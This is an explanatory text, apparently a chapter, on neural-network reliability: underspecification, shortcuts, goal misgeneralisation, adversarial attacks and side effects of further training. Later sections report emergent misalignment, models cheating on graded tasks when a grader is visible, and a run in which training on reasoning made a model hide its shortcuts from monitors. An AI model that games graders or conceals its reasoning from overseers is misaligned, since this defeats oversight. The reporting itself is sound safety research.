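When the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest either checking every disturbance, which is feasible only for small sets, or changing the disturbances. For example, a developer could replace words with words of similar meaning instead of adding typing errors, since the scores are then usually normally distributed. The resulting certificate would not cover typing errors, even if users make them often.

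RoMA covers the surroundings of one input. An extension called gRoMA covers a whole category, such as images with a pedestrian. It draws random inputs from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. The average excludes inputs that the network already misclassifies, so a separate test has to measure how common they are. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the average may be from its true value. With 10,000 inputs the margin is again about 1.4 percentage points, however small the individual estimates are.

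Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic braking system and adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They describe the procedure but give no measured failure rate for a real system. RoMA gives a probability per disturbed image, which would have to be converted before it could be compared with the hourly limit. At ten images per second, that limit corresponds to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per image.

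They also note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of 10⁻⁹ requires at 99% confidence, but do not give the number. Even if the limit applied to each image rather than each hour, and every local estimate were zero, gRoMA would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take about 73 million years to test at a thousand inputs per second.

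## Networks with the same test score that behave differently

Two networks can have the same score on a held-out test set and behave very differently on other inputs. The transformers that passed every addition check and then made errors on different sums were a mild case. The differences can be much larger under distribution shift, when the inputs a network receives in use differ from its training data.

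### How the starting weights affect the result

Many weight settings often fit the training data equally well. We can see how training ends up at one of them by removing h2 from the six-weight network and fixing the weight from h1 to the output at 1. This leaves two weights, a from x1 and b from x2, and the output is ReLU(a·x1 + b·x2). If x1 is positive and x2 is three times x1 in every training example, the output is ReLU((a + 3b)·x1), which equals the desired 2·x1 whenever a + 3b = 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and they all fit the training data equally well.

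Since x2 is three times x1, the gradient of b is always three times that of a. Gradient descent therefore changes b by three times as much as a at every step, and 3a − b keeps its starting value throughout training. Where training ends depends on that value:

| Starting a and b | Update rule | Final a and b | Output for (0.2, 0.6) | Output for (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Gradient descent | 0.26 and 0.58 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
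| 1 and 0.1 | Gradient descent | 1.07 and 0.31 | 0.4 | 1.225 |
| 1.9 and −0.3 | Gradient descent | 2 and 0 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Adam | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

All four networks have a loss of zero on the training set and on any held-out test set from the same source. For the input (1, 0.5), only the network with weights 2 and 0 gives the correct output of 2. Adam reaches different weights from gradient descent because it cancels the factor of three between the gradients and moves both weights by the same amount.

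In practice, software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the training examples. The order matters in larger networks because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier batches produced. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks with equally good held-out performance. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the task. An example of such a conflict is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks did predict the label in those images, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same fault. By contrast, if networks that differ only in their seed behave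 differently under a shift, the data did not determine that behaviour.

### Fifty image classifiers and a hundred language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, and trained them further on ImageNet, varying only the seed and the method for setting some starting weights. They tested all the networks on ImageNet photographs with strong artificial distortions and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

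| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images hardly helped to predict its score on distorted images. Even networks with similar average scores often gave different answers for the same image. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

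The researchers found the same problem in a medical system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions of the system varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The results of a similar study of a skin-condition classifier were less clear, because chance could explain most of the differences between skin types.

An earlier language study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), produced a wider spread with BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers trained 100 networks from the same pretrained copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The networks differed only in the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. On a test set like the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of networks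 agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average.

The researchers then used sentence pairs that a network cannot judge by shared words alone. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On these pairs, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A network that scored 0% behaved as if a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other one. The standard test did not distinguish networks using this rule from those using grammar. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the two groups lie in separate regions of low loss, so training had reached two different kinds of solution.

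### Seeds and recent language models

Current language models are far larger than BERT, and few developers can afford to train one many times. Most of the recent evidence therefore comes from small models, or from large ones that researchers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower data set.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight model to reason in Greek. They did this three times with different seeds:

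| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers not in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

In this case a standard test would have revealed the difference. But the 7.7-point gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers had tried, so a single run would not have reliably shown what the method produces, and three runs are too few to show how often a bad one occurs. All three versions reasoned in Greek, which suggests that the training data determined that behaviour much more firmly than they did the logic score.

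Safety-relevant behaviour can also depend on the training run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the harmful requests a model fails to refuse depend much more on its particular pretraining run than on its training data.

Equal scores can also hide differences that appear only after more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of a one-billion-weight model with the same seed, varying only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining data. After the same instruction training, the versions scored within about one point of each other on tests of ability, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests. The researchers then trained all six on the same examples of preferred answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage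 points in the version whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text, and by 24.0 in the version whose pretraining ended with text about safety.

### Shortcuts and the CoinRun experiment

A shortcut is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in every situation where people will use the network. Shared words were a shortcut for BERT. In the two-weight example, x2 was a shortcut because it predicted the answer in training as well as x1 did. Developers can test for a shortcut they suspect, but nobody knows all of a model's biases in advance, as *SPELUNKA* (2026) notes. The paper proposes a way to find shortcuts in models that process images and text.

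*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how completely a network can follow a shortcut. The network was trained by reinforcement learning to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A program generated 100,000 different levels, so the network had to learn general skills rather than memorise a few routes.

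The trained network played such levels well. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The network still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but in training, going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward, so it could not make the update steps favour one over the other.

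A player that could not see the coin would still sometimes run into it, so the researchers calculated how often. The trained network missed the coin somewhat less often than such a player would, so the coin influenced its behaviour at least a little.

The network might have been heading for the wall rather than simply going right. To test this, the researchers made the wall passable. The network reached it 114 times and each time went through and continued to the right. Training also used a second output, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. Its estimate was highest at the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. The two outputs had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same rewards.

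Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The network keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something the developers didn't intend. The researchers contrast this with a loss of skill, in which the player gets stuck or dies. In another of their experiments, a network learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Nothing in its training showed whether colour or shape mattered. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

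Unlike the BERT models, networks with different seeds behaved consistently in these experiments. Developers who trained several copies and looked for disagreements would have missed the fault, because all the copies shared it.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a repeat of the experiment, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. Another method, in *CoinRun* (2023), lets the network keep learning in the changed levels without any reward. These remedies require developers either to know which feature to vary or to have access to the new conditions.

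### Adversarial examples

An attacker can search for inputs that make a network fail. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer.

Simple arithmetic shows how small changes can have a large effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. Suppose the colour values range from 0 to 1, and a unit has one weight for each, with an average absolute size of 0.01. The attacker raises an input by 0.03 if its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.03 if its weight is negative. Each change then pushes the unit's sum in the same direction, and the total is

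3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92

If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With weights that are all 0.01 in size, the sum would typically move by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.017. Choosing the directions deliberately moves the sum 55 times as far, although each input changes by the same amount.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this explanation and pointed out that the effect can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. A typical ImageNet network takes 150,528 inputs, so with the same average weight and shift, the sum would move by about 45.

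For a whole network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, which the backward pass can supply if it continues through one more layer. The simplest attack is

x ← x + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

where x is an input and ε is the largest change allowed. This resembles an update step, except that the weights stay fixed and the input moves in the direction that raises the loss.

The arithmetic is exact for the sum entering one unit but approximate for a network with many layers. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that changing an image in the direction of such an attack crosses more boundaries between the network's straight-line rules than changing it in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the network follows a single straight-line rule near each image, although attacks based on that assumption still work.

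The change to the inputs that most increases a network's error depends on its weights, so it can differ between networks with equal test scores. For a simplified type of very wide network, D'Amour and colleagues calculated that a small shift in the inputs, chosen for one network, could triple its error while hardly affecting another network that differed only in its random weights.

### Adversarial training and its cost

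The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which replaces the usual loss on each example with the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over the weights: average of [maximum of L(x + d) over all changes d within the limit]

In each training step, the computer first alters the images in a batch, usually through several small changes that raise the loss while staying within the limit. It then updates the weights using the altered images. Each change needs its own forward and backward pass, so with seven changes per batch, training takes about eight times as much computation as it would on unaltered images.

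*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 186 adversarially trained image classifiers from a public leaderboard whose latest entries date from 2024. The leaderboard's standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. The right-hand column shows how much lower the networks' ordinary accuracy is than that of the same design without adversarial training, where a figure for that exact design exists.

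| Images | Largest change allowed | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.03) per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total length | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The best CIFAR-10 network defended against pixel changes of up to 8/255 is right on 93.6% of ordinary images but only 75.28% of attacked ones. The best network without such a defence is right on 99.5% of ordinary images.

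The arithmetic for a single unit suggests one reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker can change the unit's sum by at most ε times the total of its absolute weights, so adversarial training favours smaller totals. The unit then relies less on faint patterns spread over many pixels, even if they help to classify ordinary images.

Networks that are equally accurate on ordinary images can differ greatly in accuracy under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for several adversarially trained classifiers on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Three of them classified 75.3%, 75.3% and 75.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, their accuracy fell to 38.8%, 47.0% and 53.6%, respectively. The networks differed in design and training,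 so the random seed does not explain these differences, but nobody could have predicted them from the scores on the unaltered photographs.

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on a network's accuracy against the permitted changes, because a stronger attack might find more errors. A lower limit requires a proof that no permitted change alters the answer. All of these figures apply only to changes of the stated kind and size, so they are little help in predicting how the network will perform in fog or with an unfamiliar camera.

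### Whether larger models and broader data solve the problem

Many of these experiments used small networks and narrow training sets. A large model trained on very varied data arguably has fewer shortcuts, since a misleading feature is less likely to predict the right answer across all the data. The CoinRun and BiT results support this argument. BiT did better than ResNet-50 on every distorted or unusual set of images in the table.

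There is also evidence that larger models depend less on the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the last layer of a language model with random weights 80 times and trained each version further. With half a billion weights, the versions formed two groups on a multiple-choice test. One group scored near zero because it could not follow the answer format, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion weights, all the versions scored about as well as guessing or better. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such random successes to whether and when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs.

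Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Late in training, the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again, but those of the smallest never did. Predictions for rare words still differed more at the end of training than at the start. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 training runs of models in the same size range and describes training as largely stable, with some exceptions. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a bound for a simplified transformer in which the size of the shift the model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity. Tests on 21 pretrained models broadly matched this trend.

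Other measurements show that size does not reliably help. The BiT copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies on ObjectNet and on images with changed contrast, even though their average accuracy was higher. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that enlarging ordinary classifiers did not improve results on two image collections with a distribution shift, and that only the first increase in size helped on a third.

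In some cases, larger models were less stable. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) measured how often models that read images and text changed their answer when text was placed over the image. The model with 2 billion weights changed its answer on 25.4% of the questions, and the one with 32 billion on 39.3%. On another set of questions, the larger models changed more often from right to wrong, and also from wrong to right.

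Average performance often improves while the gap between familiar and new conditions remains. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested models for data in tables and found that better models also did better when conditions changed. But models trained on real data lost about as much accuracy under the change as models trained on artificial data. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), larger models often reduced their error more under familiar conditions than under new ones, which widened the relative gap.

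Broad training data also make robustness tests harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model may appear robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. A good score then shows that the model handles familiar inputs, although the testers thought they were using unfamiliar ones.

Larger models and broader data often improve average performance under a shift, sometimes by a lot. This is a good reason to use them, but it doesn't guarantee good performance under every shift. If a larger model reduces the error rate on foggy images from 10% to 2%, developers still don't know an upper limit on its error rate in snow, or on inputs where it follows a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

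D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour an application needs. Developers can compare accuracy between groups within the test set, measure it on data from a different source, or change one feature of an input that should not affect the answer and check whether it does. In CoinRun, moving the coin exposed the fault.

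## Side effects of correcting a fault by further training

Developers who find a fault, such as a CoinRun player that ignores the coin, usually try to correct it by training the network further on examples of the right behaviour. This changes weights that the network also uses for other inputs, so its output for those inputs changes too. Some of these changes are improvements, but others are new faults, occasionally on subjects that have little to do with the training examples.

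### How a step on one example affects another

Suppose an update step uses only example A. It changes each weight by −η times that weight's gradient for A. To find the effect on the loss for another example, B, multiply each weight's change by its gradient for B and add up the results:

change in loss on B ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

The dot product g_A · g_B is the sum, over all the weights, of the gradient for A times the gradient for B. *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives the rule from a Taylor expansion that omits terms depending on the square of the step's length.

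In the example network, let A be (1, 0.5) with target 2, and B be (0, 1) with target 0. Only two weights have a nonzero gradient for B, because x1 is 0 and h2 is inactive:

| Weight | Gradient for (1, 0.5) | Gradient for (0, 1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 to y | −0.75 | 0.25 | −0.1875 |
| x2 to h1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

The dot product is −0.4375, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the step that reduces the loss on (1, 0.5) should raise the loss on (0, 1) by about 0.044. The actual rise is 0.05, from 0.125 to 0.175, because the output for (0, 1) moves from 0.5 to 0.591, further from the desired 0.

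In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018), Riemer, Cases and colleagues call the effect transfer when the dot product is positive and interference when it is negative. The dot product is the same in either order, so a step on (0, 1) would harm (1, 0.5) by about the same amount. Developers could avoid interference completely by using separate weights for every example, but then training on one picture of a runway would not help with the next.

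The dot-product rule cannot predict harm to inputs that the network already gets exactly right. For (0.3, 0.9), the original network correctly outputs 0.6. The error is zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero, and so is its dot product with any other example's gradient. The step on (1, 0.5) still raises the output to 0.726, which is outside the tolerance of 0.1. Any change in the output raises a loss of zero, and here the increase comes entirely from terms that the rule leaves out.

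If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this one step reduces the share of outputs that miss the tolerance from 87.2% to 85.5%. It corrects the outputs for 6.1% of all inputs but introduces errors for another 4.4%, which is about a third of the inputs the network had right before.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported that a network trained on one task and then only on another can lose much of what it learned first. Researchers now call this catastrophic forgetting. Batches for the second task contain no examples of the first task, so no gradient counteracts weight changes that harm performance on it.

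Developers also train language models in successive phases, but the models usually forget less. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question, on 12 public benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. Training a base model to reason often brought large gains in mathematics and logic, but also greater forgetting on questions about culture.

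Some of the apparent losses were changes in how a model answered. A model trained on code might answer a question about a US president with a program that contained the answer where the grader could not easily find it. The knowledge may still have been in the weights, but that would not have helped a user who needed a plain answer.

### Cases that an update newly gets wrong

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the term "negative flip" for a case that the old network gets right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of the ImageNet test photographs, but on 10.4% only one of them was right, so replacing one with the other would introduce new errors on about 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet, an early classifier, with a much more accurate network caused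 negative flips on 3% of the photographs.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips between successive releases of open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, as a share of the answers the old model had right. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH are tests of mathematics.

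| Update | Test | Change in average score | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 points | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 points | 23.6% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH | +1.8 points | 55.2% |

The multiple-choice figures overstate the loss, because a model that guessed correctly before the update may guess wrongly after it. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that flip in this way as

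(1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

where k is the number of options. With ten options, chance would account for about 110 of the 365 negative flips between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro. Guessing can hardly explain the flips in the mathematics tests, where the models had to work out the answer themselves.

These figures show that a developer who compares only average scores can miss many new errors. The updates involved far more than correcting one fault, so the figures don't measure the effect of a small correction.

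### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Further training can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the training data never mention. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, describes a fine-tuned model that advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

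As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code. These models did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. A second control used insecure code that had been requested for educational purposes, and those models did not show the effect either. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever is answering, since giving a student the insecure code they asked for implies no ill will.

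In a follow-up experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on a harmless task, giving the 19th-century names of birds. The model began to express 19th-century opinions, for instance about the place of women.

One explanation involves features, which are patterns in the outputs of a hidden layer. Researchers find them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break those outputs into patterns, only a few of which are active at once. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned.

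In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting these features in misaligned models brought the rate back close to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of the features and found stories about villains and domination.

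On this account, insecure code and advice to a bored user depend on the same weights, which represent a kind of character, and the fine-tuning strengthens that character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the process as an erosion of earlier safety training. Both may be happening, because Vetter and colleagues also found that the fine-tuning suppressed features connected with safety and the assistant role.

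How far the effect spreads varies between experiments. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of tasks where doing so caused only minor harm. Their rate of successful exploitation on tasks where it caused serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so this is weaker evidence that the effect spreads to unrelated subjects.

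In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, also described by Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary version when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape. It could be induced to do these things if the prompt said that the answer would be graded and a grader was visible, so a safety test without a visible grader would have missed the fault.

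### Training on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an analysis from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The analysis covered a run in which training acted directly on the written reasoning, and looked for shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. A model trained this way could either take fewer shortcuts or stop mentioning them.

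During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these figures all count the same kind of solution, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that training on the reasoning caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors, according to a passage from the same report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

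Shortcuts had apparently become more common, and the training had made the written reasoning, the usual evidence of them, less reliable. A developer who judged the run by that reasoning alone would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer.

### Replaying old data

The most direct remedy for interference is replay, which mixes stored examples of earlier tasks into the new batches. If the step on (1, 0.5) also uses (0, 1), the loss on (0, 1) rises to 0.131 instead of 0.175. This also weakens the correction, so the output for (1, 0.5) reaches 1.10 instead of 1.25.

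Riemer and colleagues combined replay with a training method that favours weights at which the gradients of different examples agree. The combination consistently did better than earlier methods, and its advantage grew as the tasks changed more and as fewer old examples were stored.

Replay, which means including old data in the new training, protects average performance on old tasks better than it protects individual answers. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) considers developers who return to the original pretrained model and fine-tune it on all the old and new data together. The resulting model still has many negative flips, which are cases it gets wrong that the model it replaces got right.

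### Limiting what may change

Another approach restricts the weight changes themselves. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) allows only changes ΔW to a layer's weights for which

ΔW × x = 0

for the stored inputs x to that layer. The layer then computes the same sums for those inputs as before. To protect (0, 1) in the example network, the weights from x2 and the weight from h1 to the output must stay fixed. Applying the step to the other three weights leaves the output for (0, 1) at exactly 0.5 and raises the output for (1, 0.5) to 1.15.

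The method protects only stored inputs. For example, the output for (0.2, 0.6), which was not stored, rises from the correct value of 0.4 to 0.42. Protecting more inputs also leaves fewer ways to correct the fault. A layer with two inputs cannot change at all once the method protects two independent examples, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0). In practice, the method enforces the condition only approximately. In a test on CIFAR-100 split into successive tasks, stricter enforcement reduced interference and improved accuracy.

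Yan and colleagues limit changes to the output instead of the weights. Their focal distillation adds a term to the usual loss on each example:

(α + β × c) × distance between the new and old networks' outputs

Here c is 1 if the old network was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the new network has most reason to imitate the old one where the old one was right. The researchers trained the same design of image classifier twice on ImageNet and counted negative flips as a share of all test images:

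| Method | Error rate of the new network | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on examples the old network had right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles | 25.98% | 1.70% |

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. Here both the old and the new classifier were ensembles, with about 16 times as many weights as a single network, so they take much more computation to run. Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips with little loss of accuracy, but more than one image in 50 still went from right to wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns that when an update adds new classes, protecting the old ones can leave the network undertrained on the new ones.

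Two other ideas have done less well. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of models before and after training. In two of the three cases, mixing in even a little of the old weights made the model worse. Sheng and Lu kept the old model available and sent it the 10% of inputs that seemed most likely to flip. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in a third.

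### Regression tests

Developers can rerun a saved set of tests on a network after every change, as software engineers do with their programs. These regression tests reveal negative flips among the saved cases if developers compare the answers one by one, but they do not prevent side effects. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) cites work that makes a limit on the negative flip rate part of the training objective. The researchers then relaxed the limit into an extra term in the loss, so training discourages flips without ruling them out.

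The saved cases can reveal a side effect only if they cover the behaviour that changes. A set of programming tasks would not have revealed what Betley's models said about Hitler, and someone correcting a fault in code would have had no obvious reason to ask about him.

### Test results after a change of weights

For a network with new weights, the failure rate measured before the change gives only a limit:

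new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + negative flip rate

A negative flip is an input that the old network got right and the new network gets wrong, and the negative flip rate is the share of all inputs that are negative flips. The new network's error rate can't exceed the old network's error rate plus the negative flip rate, because every input the new network gets wrong is either a negative flip or one the old network also got wrong. But developers can't know the negative flip rate without running the new network.

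For a classifier, developers can avoid some of the labelling. The two networks must disagree on any negative flip (an input the old network got right and the new one gets wrong), and developers can count disagreements without knowing which answer is right. Suppose the old network passed 10,000 independent tests and the two networks agree on 10,000 fresh inputs from the same source. By the zero-failure rule, the old network's failure rate and the disagreement rate are each at most 0.03% with 95% confidence, so the new network's failure rate is at most 0.06% with at least 90% confidence. Developers would need billions of comparisons to show in this way that a correction has preserved a failure rate of one in a billion.

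A correction can also make the test set unreliable for measuring failures. If developers train on the failed cases, or use test scores to choose among several corrected versions, they need fresh cases to estimate the new failure rate.

People who use another company's model may not realise that their evidence about its behaviour is out of date. In July 2026, Google updated its open model Gemma 4 without changing the name. The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* reports that the 31-billion-weight version scored 10.1 points higher on one test after the update, and that users objected to the unchanged name. Earlier test results for "Gemma 4" described a system that behaved differently, whether the improvement came from the weights or from the software around them.

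Proofs about the old weights do not automatically apply to the new ones. The specification and the operating domain remain valid after a correction, as do any test inputs and correct answers not used to make it.

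## Errors in stored weights and in arithmetic

A network's weights can also change without further training. Developers round them to save memory, and faults in memory chips alter single bits. Processors sometimes miscalculate. Even without a fault, the same weights and input can give slightly different outputs from one run to the next.

### How far a weight error moves the output

Backpropagation normally gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. If the backward pass starts from the output y instead, it gives ∂y/∂w, the rate at which the output changes. An error of Δw in one weight then changes the output by about ∂y/∂w × Δw. Errors in the other weights alter that rate slightly, but this adds only products of two small errors, which are small enough to ignore. Adding up the effects of all the weights gives the sensitivity rule:

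change in y ≈ sum over all weights of (∂y/∂w × Δw)

In the example network with input (1, 0.5), the rates are 0.75 and 0.5 for the weights out of h1 and h2, 1 and 0.5 for the weights into h1, and 0.5 and 0.25 for the weights into h2. These add up to 3.5, so if each weight may be wrong by up to 0.01, the output can change by about 0.035. Raising all six weights by 0.01 takes the output from 1 to 1.0353. If the errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and the output typically changes by only about 0.015.

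Later layers can amplify an error or damp it. An error in h2 reaches the output at half its size, because the weight out of h2 is 0.5. Ten layers that each doubled an error would make it 1,024 times larger, and ten that each halved it would shrink it by the same factor. Errors in different layers can also compound. If every weight in a ReLU network without biases is 1% too large, the output is 2% too large with two layers of weights and 64% too large with fifty.

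ReLU can block an error completely. For the input (0, 1), the sum entering h2 is −1, so the weight of −1 from x2 to h2 could be too high by up to 1 without changing the output. With a larger error, h2 becomes active and the output starts to change. The sensitivity rule would not predict this change, because it uses the rates at the original weights, where the rate is zero.

The effect of a fixed-size error in a weight also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights into h1 by 100 and dividing the weight out of it by 100 leaves the function unchanged. But h1 is then 75 for the input (1, 0.5), so an error of 0.01 in its outgoing weight moves the output by 0.75 instead of 0.0075. A 1% error in that weight has the same effect in both versions.

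A classifier's answer changes only if an error reverses the order of its two highest scores. Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, call the difference between these scores the classification margin. If errors can move each score by at most Q, the answer stays the same when the margin is more than 2Q, because the highest score can fall by Q while the next one rises by Q.

### Rounding weights to fewer bits

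Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to a nearby value. In the version that Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) use in *SANAI*, a group of weights shares a step size s, and the computer stores a whole number q for each weight:

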